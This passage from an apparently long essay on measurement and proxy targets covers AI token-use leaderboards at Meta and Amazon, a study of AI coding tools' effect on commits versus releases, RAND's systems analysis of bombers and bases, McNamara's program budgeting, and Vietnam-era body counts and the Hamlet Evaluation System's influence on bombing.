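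These results are compatible with Locke and Latham's, because most goal experiments measure output on the task with the goal, while the software company's costs appeared in its prices. Goals work well when people control the result, the count is hard to fake, and someone would notice damage to anything it leaves out. Deming is right where results depend mainly on equipment, materials or luck, and he is right about gaming wherever narrowly passing a threshold earns a large reward. The logging company also avoided what he feared most by not punishing drivers who missed the goal.

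### Ranking employees by their use of AI

In 2026 several technology companies repeated the experiment with quotas, this time counting *tokens*, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. Companies can easily count how many tokens each employee uses, and *tokenmaxxing* means using as many as possible to raise that count. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that a Meta employee built to rank about 85,000 colleagues. They used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

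Amazon had a similar ranking, Kirorank, named after its AI coding platform. Some employees ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon closed it in May, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. The company had said that token use would not count in performance reviews, but employees suspected that managers were tracking it anyway. According to Mediaweek, one employee cheated after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon announced that the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use the tools, 404 Media reported, while a spokesperson said that a group of employees had built it and never meant it to promote AI use for its own sake.

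Luck has little to do with the token leaderboard. Unlike a worker with a bead paddle, who has no control over the count, an engineer has almost complete control over token use and can run up millions of tokens without producing anything. The leaderboard failed because tokens are an input, and a very poor proxy for useful software once people compete over them.

Amazon has not abandoned such figures. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers, calls counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" and warns against using them as targets. But the memo also says that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that engineers may reasonably consider them when thinking about their careers. The correlation is weak support for judging individuals by these counts, because good engineers may find more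 uses for AI. It is also likely to weaken if people start raising their counts to get promoted.

The memo's practical advice is better. It asks managers to find out why the lowest tenth of users get little from the tools, and whether the highest tenth deliver more. It also asks engineers who find that AI does not help with a task to document why, which it calls "a finding, not a failing". Deming could have approved of that, as long as nobody treated the lowest tenth as a list of poor performers, since every ranking has a lowest tenth. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) adds that Amazon wants more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. The company also tracks how many regularly use AI to write useful code, which is closer to the objective than tokens but still gives little information about what customers get.

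### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows how much these measures can differ. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

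| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other.

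In a simplified version of one stage, let *X* be the amount of code arriving for review and *H* the human effort available to review it, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a finished output of *Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If review effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 percent, and any further increase adds little.

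The study also found that new apps had become more common overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

The study was not a randomized trial, and it covers little of the software that companies write for their own use. Releases are also a proxy, since one release today may contain more improvements than one did in 2022. Still, the gap between 180 and 30 percent is large enough to matter when choosing a target. A company that set a quota for commits would push developers to produce more of them when there were already plenty and code was waiting for review. Deming would have told the company to improve its review process, which individual developers cannot fix by writing code faster.

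## Systems analysis at RAND and the Pentagon

The wartime researchers could compare convoys and depth charges because crews brought back results every day. After 1945, the U.S. Air Force had to choose bombers that would enter service years later and might fight the Soviet Union, an enemy it had never faced, in a kind of nuclear war that nobody had fought.

Analysts developed *systems analysis* to compare whole alternative systems by cost and effectiveness. A bomber system, for example, includes crews, tankers, bases and bombs as well as aircraft. The analyst estimates what each alternative would cost over several years and what it would achieve.

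Systems analysis came from RAND, a research organization in Santa Monica, California. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, feared losing his scientists to universities and industry, so in 1945 he pledged $10 million of leftover research money to keep some of them working on future wars. RAND began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

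Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, used the term "systems analysis" for the study of a military operation together with all the activities around it, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. A wartime analyst could take the bomber as given and ask how high it should fly, but Paxson had to ask which bomber to build, and the answer depended on its bases, its targets and the Soviet defenses it would meet ten years later. He had no records for many of these things and had to assume numbers, and a wrong assumption about a future nuclear war might go unnoticed for the whole life of an aircraft.

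### Paxson's bombers

Paxson's study of strategic bombing, finished in 1950, looked for the force that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union for the money. By most accounts, his team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. The winner was a large fleet of cheap propeller aircraft, which would overwhelm the defenses by sheer numbers.

Paxson's team had not counted the lives of the crews. According to Banzhaf (2020), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II*, this offended the Air Force's leaders, many of them former pilots, and biased the result toward the cheap propeller bombers over the jets they preferred. They considered RAND's first product "a classic case of garbage in, garbage out".

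Suppose that one plan costs $4 billion and loses 3,000 airmen, while another destroys the same targets for $5 billion and loses 1,000. An analyst who compares only the money will choose the first plan, thereby setting the price of an airman's life at zero. The second plan is better for anyone willing to pay more than $500,000 to save an airman.

The objection suited the generals, who wanted jets anyway, but it was correct. More computing would not have answered it, because Paxson could have run 400,000 more combinations through the same criterion and got the same kind of result. RAND rushed out a follow-up by Paxson's assistant, Edward Quade, that incorporated some of the criticism and narrowed the question to the type of bomber.

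### Wohlstetter's bases

In the summer of 1951 RAND began another Air Force study of where to put its bombers later in the decade. Most would be B-47s, about 1,600 in all. A B-47 could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refueling, but the American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases at home and move them overseas when war broke out, to a network of about 70 bases.

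The obvious task was to find the cheapest set of bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, asked instead how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack on those bases. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways of operating the same bombers:

- fighting from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union
- fighting from overseas bases farther back
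- flying from the United States and refueling in the air
- flying from the United States and landing overseas only to refuel

Bases close to enemy territory saved fuel but left the bombers exposed. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, so their crews would have had too little warning to fly the aircraft away. Bases farther back would have helped against ordinary bombs, because the enemy could not have raided them as often, but a single atomic bomb could destroy most of the aircraft on a base.

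Keeping the bombers at home was safer, but the tankers needed to refuel them in the air were very expensive. Extending the B-47's radius to 3,600 miles this way tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. An overseas refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. To destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, a campaign with air refueling cost 3.2 times as much as one with ground refueling.

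The fourth system came out best. Its bombers would spend only two or three hours on the most exposed bases, and the Soviets would have to guess which of many bases the bombers were using.

Wohlstetter and colleagues also calculated the effect of keeping the Air Force's overseas bases and spending more on radar, fighters and shelters. The cost of each bomber bought would rise by 30 percent, but the cost of each bomber that survived to fight would fall by 35 percent. The choice of measure therefore mattered a great deal, because someone who looked only at the cost per bomber bought would have rejected the plan. The two figures imply that the share of bombers surviving would double, since the cost per survivor is the cost per bomber bought divided by the share that survives, and 1.3/0.65 = 2.

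A surprise attack using 120 atomic bombs might also destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States, given the defenses planned for 1956. Adequate warning could reduce the loss to less than 20 percent. Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended more radar and an automatic order to evacuate the bombers when unidentified aircraft appeared on the screens, even if this caused two or three needless evacuations a year.

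### What made the second study persuasive

The team had no real attack to check these numbers against, so it tested whether its answer held under different assumptions. It first assumed that the Soviets would send 30 bombs and 200 bombers against the American force, and then 120 bombs and 400 bombers. Under the heavier attack, the close overseas bases became as expensive as refueling in the air, while ground refueling was almost unaffected.

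The team also made some assumptions that favored the losing options. For example, it did not count the bombers that the air-refueled force would lose during repeated refuelings. RAND's analysts called this an *a fortiori* comparison, in which an option wins even under assumptions that favor the alternatives. Paxson's result, by contrast, had depended on leaving out a cost that would have weakened his case.

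Wohlstetter's plan was also easier to accept because it let the Air Force keep its jets. It needed about as many bombers as the Air Force already intended to buy, somewhat fewer tankers and the same overseas sites. Generals who had resented a study that left out their crews could easily agree that the force should not be lost on the ground. The Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, asked for faster work in 1952, and RAND briefed the results extensively at headquarters and in the commands.

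The study's influence is easy to exaggerate, since Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that Air Force plans were already moving toward the system they recommended. Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, did not accept their premise. He told a government adviser in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, a plan that made losses on the ground a smaller problem.

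RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* treats analysis as "constructive, not judicial". Under great uncertainty, the analyst does more good by inventing a system that works in many possible futures than by ranking those already proposed. On this view, the basing study's main contribution was a workable combination of home bases and refueling stops, and the exact cost ratios mattered less.

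### The criterion problem

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, thought analysts paid too little attention to choosing their criteria. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) warned that "using the wrong criteria is equivalent to answering the wrong questions", and that quantitative methods could then be worse than useless to government and industry. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, Hitch and McKean (1960) extended the argument to the whole defense budget. They considered how much a nation has to spend, what share it should give to defense, and how efficiently the armed forces use that share.

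A *criterion* is the test used to choose one option over another. Ideally, an analyst would add up everything the nation gains and loses from each option, but nobody can do this, so analysts use a proxy such as the number of targets destroyed. The *criterion problem* is to find a test that ranks the options as the true objective would.

Suboptimization makes the problem harder. No one can plan a whole defense policy in a single calculation, so officials divide it into parts and give each part its own criterion. Larger convoys, for instance, reduced the share of ships lost, but they took longer to assemble, moved at the speed of the slowest ship and crowded the ports on arrival. An admiral who judged convoys only by losses could have made them so large that less cargo reached Britain each month. Hitch and McKean accepted that some suboptimization is unavoidable. The remedy is to check each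 part's criterion against the larger purpose it serves.

They were especially wary of choosing systems by the highest ratio of effect to cost. Suppose one system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 100 for $12 billion. The smaller system has the better ratio, at 10 targets per billion dollars compared with about 8.3, but it cannot accomplish a mission that requires destroying 90 targets.

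Nine copies of the smaller system would do the job for $9 billion only if each copy destroyed ten new targets. In that case, choosing by the ratio would be right. But the easiest targets usually go first, and separate forces may hit the same ones. If there are 100 targets and each copy destroys a tenth of those still standing, *n* copies destroy 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) targets. Nine copies destroy only 61, and reaching 90 takes 22 copies at a cost of $22 billion, so the larger system is much cheaper.

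The usual solution is to fix either the job and find the system that does it at the lowest cost, or the budget and find the system that achieves the most. Wohlstetter's team did both. This still leaves open why the mission needs 90 targets rather than 60, the question McNamara's staff took up at the Pentagon.

### Program budgets and diminishing returns

McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961 and made Hitch his comptroller. At the time, each service drew up its own budget, divided into items such as pay, construction and equipment. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines would have attacked many of the same kinds of targets, but their costs appeared in different budgets and no official had to compare them.

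*Program budgeting* groups spending by purpose. Hitch put Minuteman, Polaris and the long-range bombers into a single program for strategic retaliation, and had similar programs for other purposes, such as moving troops by air and sea. The plan projected forces eight years ahead and costs five years ahead, so a weapon could no longer win approval just because its first year was cheap. The full method was called the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, or PPBS, and in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt it.

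McNamara also wanted the services to compare their proposals with alternatives. On March 8, 1961, he asked the Air Force to justify the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber, by comparing its cost and effectiveness with those of other forces. The Department of the Air Force's *Project No. 13 (Comparison of Proposed B-70 Force With Alternatives)* (1961) reached him thirteen days later. A week after that, President John F. Kennedy proposed cutting the program to a few prototypes. Three weeks is very little time to compare the strategic forces of the late 1960s, so the analysis may have confirmed a decision that was already nearly made.

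Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked at RAND, ran the group that became the Systems Analysis Office. It reviewed what the services asked for and drafted memoranda to the president setting out the options and McNamara's reasons. He and a colleague, Wayne Smith, later defended its work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The title refers above all to nuclear weapons. McNamara wanted a force that could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society, which he called *assured destruction*. Enthoven and Smith published these estimates for the early 1970s:

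| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Going from 100 to 200 delivered warheads destroys another 13 percent of Soviet industry, while going from 400 to 800 destroys only 1 percent more. By the late 1960s, McNamara's standard was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. According to the table, this takes between 200 and 400 delivered warheads, and the United States needed to own many more because some would be lost or fail.

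This was a strong argument against the much larger forces some generals wanted, but it did not prove that McNamara's standard was right. The table uses deaths and ruined factories as a proxy for deterrence, which depends on what Soviet leaders feared. Perhaps 50 warheads would have been enough to deter them. Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the Kennedy administration's missile buildup owed a great deal to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. The curve gave McNamara a reason to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though he could probably have used it to justify several smaller numbers.

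Wartime analysts had learned from experience that an enemy adapts, and a related study took account of how the Soviets might respond. Kent, an Air Force general, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief, told him to compare every kind of program for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. Kent concluded that the Soviets could cancel the benefit of American defenses by adding missiles, and that the missiles would cost less than the defenses. McNamara used this reasoning to argue against a large missile defense.

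### The TFX

Critics most often cite the case of the TFX, later named the F-111. In 1961 the Air Force wanted a strike aircraft that could fly long distances and pass under Soviet radar at high speed, while the Navy wanted a fighter that could circle high above the fleet with long-range missiles. McNamara told the services to develop a single aircraft in two versions, which he expected to save about $1 billion.

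The officers who evaluated the bids preferred Boeing's design. In November 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics because the two versions of its design had more parts in common and he thought Boeing's cost estimates were too optimistic. A Senate subcommittee under John McClellan investigated the decision for much of 1963. The Navy's version grew too heavy for comfortable use on carriers, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. The Air Force lost three of the first six F-111s it sent to Vietnam within weeks of their arrival, but it fixed many of the faults and flew the aircraft successfully into the 1990s.

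Many people blamed systems analysis for the failure of the joint aircraft, the TFX. Enthoven and Smith answered that their office had taken no part in the decision, and the government's chief auditor could find no written cost study behind McNamara's choice. The TFX is therefore better evidence against McNamara's confidence in his own judgment than against his analysts' methods. Yet Hitch and McKean had described this kind of mistake. Shared parts were a proxy for savings, and they would save money only if both services could use the aircraft.

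### The objections and the replies

Many officers thought young civilians were overruling people who knew war. In 1963 General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, publicly attacked the "defense intellectuals" around McNamara. Enthoven is said to have told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. This was a good answer for nuclear strategy but a weaker one for tanks or carriers, where officers had experience that the analysts lacked.

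Critics also complained that the analysts gave too little weight to advantages they could not price. Hodgson traces a long argument over nuclear propulsion for surface ships. Naval officers valued ships that could go almost anywhere without waiting for fuel, but McNamara doubted that this was worth the extra money and refused to make a new carrier nuclear-powered in 1963. He approved a nuclear carrier a few years later, when a newer, cheaper design needed only two reactors. His opponents could say he was belatedly admitting they had been right, although the lower cost had also changed the comparison.

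Members of Congress worried that the demand for comparisons would stifle new weapons. In July 1962 Herbert Roback, a congressional staff member, asked General Bernard Schriever, who had led development of the Atlas missile, whether the emphasis on cost and effectiveness was suppressing new systems. *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) cites this exchange as an early sign that the Air Force was struggling to innovate. The concern is reasonable, because the less anyone knows about an invention, the harder it is to forecast its cost and benefits. McNamara's defenders could reply that most of the projects he canceled were expensive and of doubtful use. The B-70 fits that description, but there is no way to count the good ideas that officers never proposed because they could not have filled in the tables.

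In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith replied that analysis was meant to assist judgment, and that the alternative was usually a bargain among the services. They wanted each side to state its assumptions so that others could challenge them. Their best example comes from Europe, where Western planners had long believed that NATO could not defend itself against 175 Soviet divisions without nuclear weapons. The Soviet army had only about twice as many soldiers as the American army, yet it was supposed to have more than ten times as many divisions. Enthoven's staff found that Soviet divisions were much smaller and that many were far below full strength. By counting men and equipment, they showed that NATO's forces were much closer in size to the Soviet bloc's than planners had thought.

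*Cost/Effectiveness*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that the services had been collecting the same facts for years and that RAND, which supplied McNamara's experts, was itself an Air Force creation. The question in its full title is whether cost-effectiveness was a "tool or club". The House Armed Services Committee complained in 1966 of an "almost obsessional dedication to cost-effectiveness".

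These critics had a point about power, because a service that wanted a new weapon now had to persuade an office that worked for McNamara. Military officers often felt that he had already decided. Publishing assumptions protects against this only if people outside the office have the time, staff and classified data to check them. The services eventually hired their own analysts, which made the debate fairer but also helped each service defend what it already wanted.

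Enthoven and Smith admitted that their office had very little influence over how the United States fought in Vietnam. They thought the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis in Washington, despite all the statistics that came back from the field.

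## Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

Many of the statistics from Vietnam came through Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. According to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), MACV took in more than 180 measures. The most notorious was the *body count*, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Senior officers used it to judge both the progress of the war and the commanders fighting it. From 1967 the Americans also graded the security of hamlets across South Vietnam, and the grades eventually influenced where the US bombed.

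### A war without a front line

Allied generals in Normandy in 1944 could see from a map whether they were winning. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation on how the U.S. Army measured its progress in Vietnam, describes captured ground as the most visible scorecard of the Normandy campaign. Even when the advance almost stopped in July, the Allies could count the hedgerows they had taken.

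American troops in Vietnam could usually take ground, but this proved little because the enemy could return once the Americans left. In the fall of 1966, eighteen American battalions took part in Operation Attleboro, northwest of Saigon. Aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of explosives, and artillery fired more than 14,000 shells in one day. These figures measure American effort. Daddis argues that American commanders, intent on destroying enemy formations, overlooked the political organization in the villages that gave the insurgents much of their strength.

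Officers needed a measure of progress to replace the map. Moïse reports that in the early 1960s they relied most on the ratio of men lost by each side and the ratio of weapons captured by each side. The weapons ratio was more accurate, probably because a unit had to produce the rifles it captured but could claim a kill without proof.

The missing front line only partly explains why the Americans counted so much. Larsen, in *Substitute for Victory*, argues that politicians used such measurements to show the press and the public that a war was going well, while commanders used them partly to keep politicians from interfering. In *Are We Winning?*, a history of how armed forces assess their operations, Mushen and Schroden (2014) find that demand for assessments rises when progress is hard to see. An army under that pressure has reason to prefer a number that it can report every week and that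 its own units can raise.

### The crossover point

Washington never allowed the Army to invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale, so the Army hoped to win by attrition, wearing down communist forces in the South. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, General Westmoreland received several goals for the year, including increasing the share of the population living in secure areas and inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. He thought inflicting those losses had to come before any major effort in the villages.

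The *crossover point* is the point at which the enemy's losses exceed its replacements. If an army of 250,000 loses 9,000 men a month and adds 7,000 replacements, it will be nearly 10 percent smaller in a year. If it adds 10,000 a month instead, it will grow, even though the body count is the same. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, add that the United States had to reach this point in a way that would last as it withdrew its own forces.

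American units could try to count *L*, but *R* depended on how many men Hanoi could and would draft, train and send south. Askonas thinks the strategy's great error was that the U.S. military vastly underestimated the casualties Hanoi would accept. Senior officers had also deliberately held down MACV's estimates of enemy strength, which showed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South in January 1968, when the communists launched the countrywide Tet Offensive. By July MACV was admitting that there had been 93,501.

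The Americans did not fully control *L* either, because the enemy could refuse to fight. American combat deaths, among the war's most reliable figures, roughly indicate how heavy the fighting was. They fell from 2,169 in May 1968, during a second communist offensive, to 600 in October, although the number of American troops had not fallen. So when the body count was low, as a HistoryNet reviewer of Daddis's work points out, the United States could not tell whether the enemy was unable to fight or was waiting for a better moment. An optimist could take a rising count as proof that the Americans were killing more of the enemy, and a falling count as proof that fewer were left to kill.

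### Counting the dead

After a battle, soldiers who held the field counted the bodies they found, and their officers reported the total. For every 100 reported dead, including any that officers had invented, MACV assumed that another 28 men had wounds so serious that they would die or never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35. This change raised the estimated losses for every 1,000 reported dead from 1,280 to 1,350, or about 5 percent.

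Moïse reports that low counts damaged an officer's chances of promotion. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), recounts a conversation Kinnard overheard in Vietnam. A brigade commander told a senior general that enemy soldiers were getting harder to find, and the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." Most officers held a field command for only six or twelve months. Askonas points out that nobody could win a district's support for the government in that time, but an aggressive commander could reliably raise his body count.

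H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led American forces against Iraq in 1991, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for the body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, so he would eventually say 250, "just to get them off your back". According to HistoryNet, General Frederick Weyand said that he had no idea what his division's body count was and did not much care. His indifference did not prevent him from later becoming the Army's chief of staff.

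Kinnard served two tours in Vietnam and became a professor of political science after retiring from the Army. In 1974 he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, promising them anonymity. Jones reports in an essay on Kinnard's book *The War Managers* (1977) that 64 percent of them, about 111 generals, completed the survey. Of these, 61 percent said that the body count was "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy losses compared with one's own) a misleading way to estimate progress.

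History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes some of the generals' comments. One wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief". Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on "a body-counting mission". The generals had passed the body counts up the chain of command themselves, so they had some reason to play the problem down, which makes their answers more credible. The survey could establish that inflation was common, but not how many false bodies were in the total.

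### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region south of Saigon. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. It captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths. *A My Lai a Month*, an investigation of the operation, points out that the guerrillas were known to be well armed.

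Part of this gap has innocent explanations. Guerrillas often carried away their comrades' rifles, and helicopter crews could not always land to collect them. An officer in the division said the crews often caught unarmed enemy soldiers in open fields, but villagers told a reporter that these people were farmers working in their rice fields. An internal Army review in the early 1970s estimated that the operation had killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians. If most of these civilians were included in the body count, they made up around half of it.

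*Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, published by the U.S. government's Vietnam War Commemoration, notes that journalists and others questioned the ratio of casualties to weapons. MACV could have questioned it at the time, since captured weapons were among its better figures. Askonas writes that officials responsible for *pacification*, the effort to bring villages under government control, were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, nevertheless gave Ewell a promotion and a higher command.

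### Inflated counts and a plausible total

Moïse thinks MACV probably did not greatly overestimate the enemy's losses, despite the false reports of deaths. American and South Vietnamese troops were in a position to see and count well under half of the communist soldiers who died. Many died of disease, artillery fire or bombing, and their comrades carried off the bodies of others. Moïse judges that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. Askonas similarly concludes that American estimates were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 percent.

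The two historians explain this differently. Askonas says that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the count, and that assessments of those deaths were more cautious than the reports of small patrols. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the areas they had shelled. If Moïse is right, the total was plausible only because two large errors happened to cancel each other out.

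Errors in body counts may cancel out across a whole country but not within a single battalion. A battalion that relied on artillery in thick jungle would report too few dead, and one with an ambitious commander would report too many. MACV could therefore have had a tolerable estimate of the enemy's total losses and still not have known which commanders were effective, even though it judged them by the count.

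The pressure for high body counts also led commanders to send soldiers on unnecessary missions and neglect work in the villages that would not show results before they left. Many writers believe it also led to civilian deaths, since a unit could report any dead Vietnamese as an enemy soldier. In 1970 the Army's general counsel considered whether the count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Dell and Querubin point to later evidence from Colombia, where the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that similar incentives led to civilian deaths.

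More careful counting would not have prevented the unnecessary missions or the neglect of villages. Ammunition fired, another of the Army's favorite figures, had a similar defect. When Kinnard took over an artillery command in May 1969, he asked to meet whoever selected its "intelligence targets". According to History News Network, the lieutenant who appeared picked points on the map at random, in areas where the Army allowed firing at night. He and his colleagues had been choosing targets this way for months, during which an accurate record of the shells fired would have made the unit look hardworking.

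### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The *Hamlet Evaluation System* (HES) was an attempt to measure something closer to the objective of government control of the countryside. American advisers graded each hamlet from A to E. In an A hamlet, the government had almost eliminated the NLF and was providing services such as schools and health care. In an E hamlet, the NLF dominated at night and government programs had little effect even by day. Another category, VC, covered hamlets fully controlled by the Viet Cong, the Americans' name for the NLF's forces. The percentages below are based on Moïse's counts of graded hamlets.

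| Date | A, B or C (reasonable government control) | A only | VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 1.3% | 33% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 2.0% | 32% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 1.5% | 35% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 2.3% | 25% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 3.9% | 5% |

The grades fell after the Tet Offensive and then rose quickly. Moïse considers them more realistic than the body count. They were still too optimistic, mainly because the careers of the American and Vietnamese officers who could influence them depended on good results. Advisers also left many hamlets ungraded, 916 in January 1968 and 1,668 a year later. Even if every ungraded hamlet was insecure, the share under reasonable control rose from 42 to 53 percent over that year, so the improvement was probably real. It was also shallow, as the government's policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification spread superficial control as widely as possible,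 and very few hamlets reached an A.

The share of the *population* living in secure hamlets was higher still, partly because American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling had driven almost everyone out of some NLF-controlled areas. Each family that fled to a government area raised the percentage, whatever it thought of the government.

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staffs collected answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a score.

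The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with equal probabilities that the hamlet belonged to each of the five classes, A to E. It then applied *Bayes's rule*, which multiplies the starting probability of each class by the probability of getting the observed answer in a hamlet of that class, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose that one question asks whether anyone has seen guerrillas nearby, and that the probability of a "yes" is 2 percent in an A hamlet, 8 percent in a B, 20 percent in a C, 30 percent in a D and 40 percent in an E. These invented figures add up to 100 percent and the classes started out equal, so after a "yes" they are also the probabilities that the hamlet belongs to each class. An A was worth 5 points and an E was worth 1, which gives an expected score of:

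5 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.40 = 2.02

Other answers in the group moved this score up or down. The computer then rounded each group's score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until only one was left. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. A difference of 0.01 in one group's score could therefore change a hamlet's grade. If a hamlet scored 4.70 and 4.49, these were rounded to 5 and 4 and combined into a 4, or a B. If the second score was 4.50 instead, both were rounded to 5 and the hamlet got an A.

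The designers got the probabilities by mailing surveys to officers in the field, telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The final score therefore rested on averaged opinions, though it looked precise. Dell and Querubin found that large changes in the score reflected real changes in security, but small differences could be arbitrary.

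Military planners saw only the final whole-number score for each hamlet. They considered it along with the positions of friendly troops and the enemy's movements when choosing where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Planners with strikes to allocate and little recent information therefore had some reason to consult the score.

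### What the bombing did

Planners may have chosen to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing, so comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would not show the effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin instead used the rounding, comparing hamlets that had fallen just below a threshold with hamlets that had landed just above it. This required the unrounded scores, which the computer had never saved. The advisers' answers survived on tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit against IBM, and the two economists found the probability tables in uncataloged papers at an Army base in Washington. With both, they recalculated the scores.

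The two groups had been similar beforehand. Over the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The average share was 28 percent. The gap did not appear in 1969, when the computer was already calculating scores but nobody was sending them to planners. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the score affected where troops went. They concluded that the rounding worked much like random assignment, changing the bombing and very little else.

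They estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village had a guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
| People had access to a primary school | −16 |
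| Households took part in noncommunist civic groups | −13 |

These estimates are imprecise. Between the score and the American withdrawal, a hamlet's being just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 percentage points. Dell and Querubin therefore had to extrapolate from this difference to one about six times as large to estimate the effect of going from no strikes to the average, which was strikes in 26 percent of months. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because military records and opinion surveys showed patterns similar to those in the advisers' answers.

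When bombing made a hamlet less secure, its next score fell and planners became more likely to bomb it again. This is why the effect of a single rounding faded only slightly, from 5.4 points in the next quarter to an average of 4.4 over the rest of the war. Two hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.51 might have been practically identical at first, but a year later the one with the lower score would probably have had more guerrillas. An official checking the system's accuracy could have taken this as proof that the original score was right.

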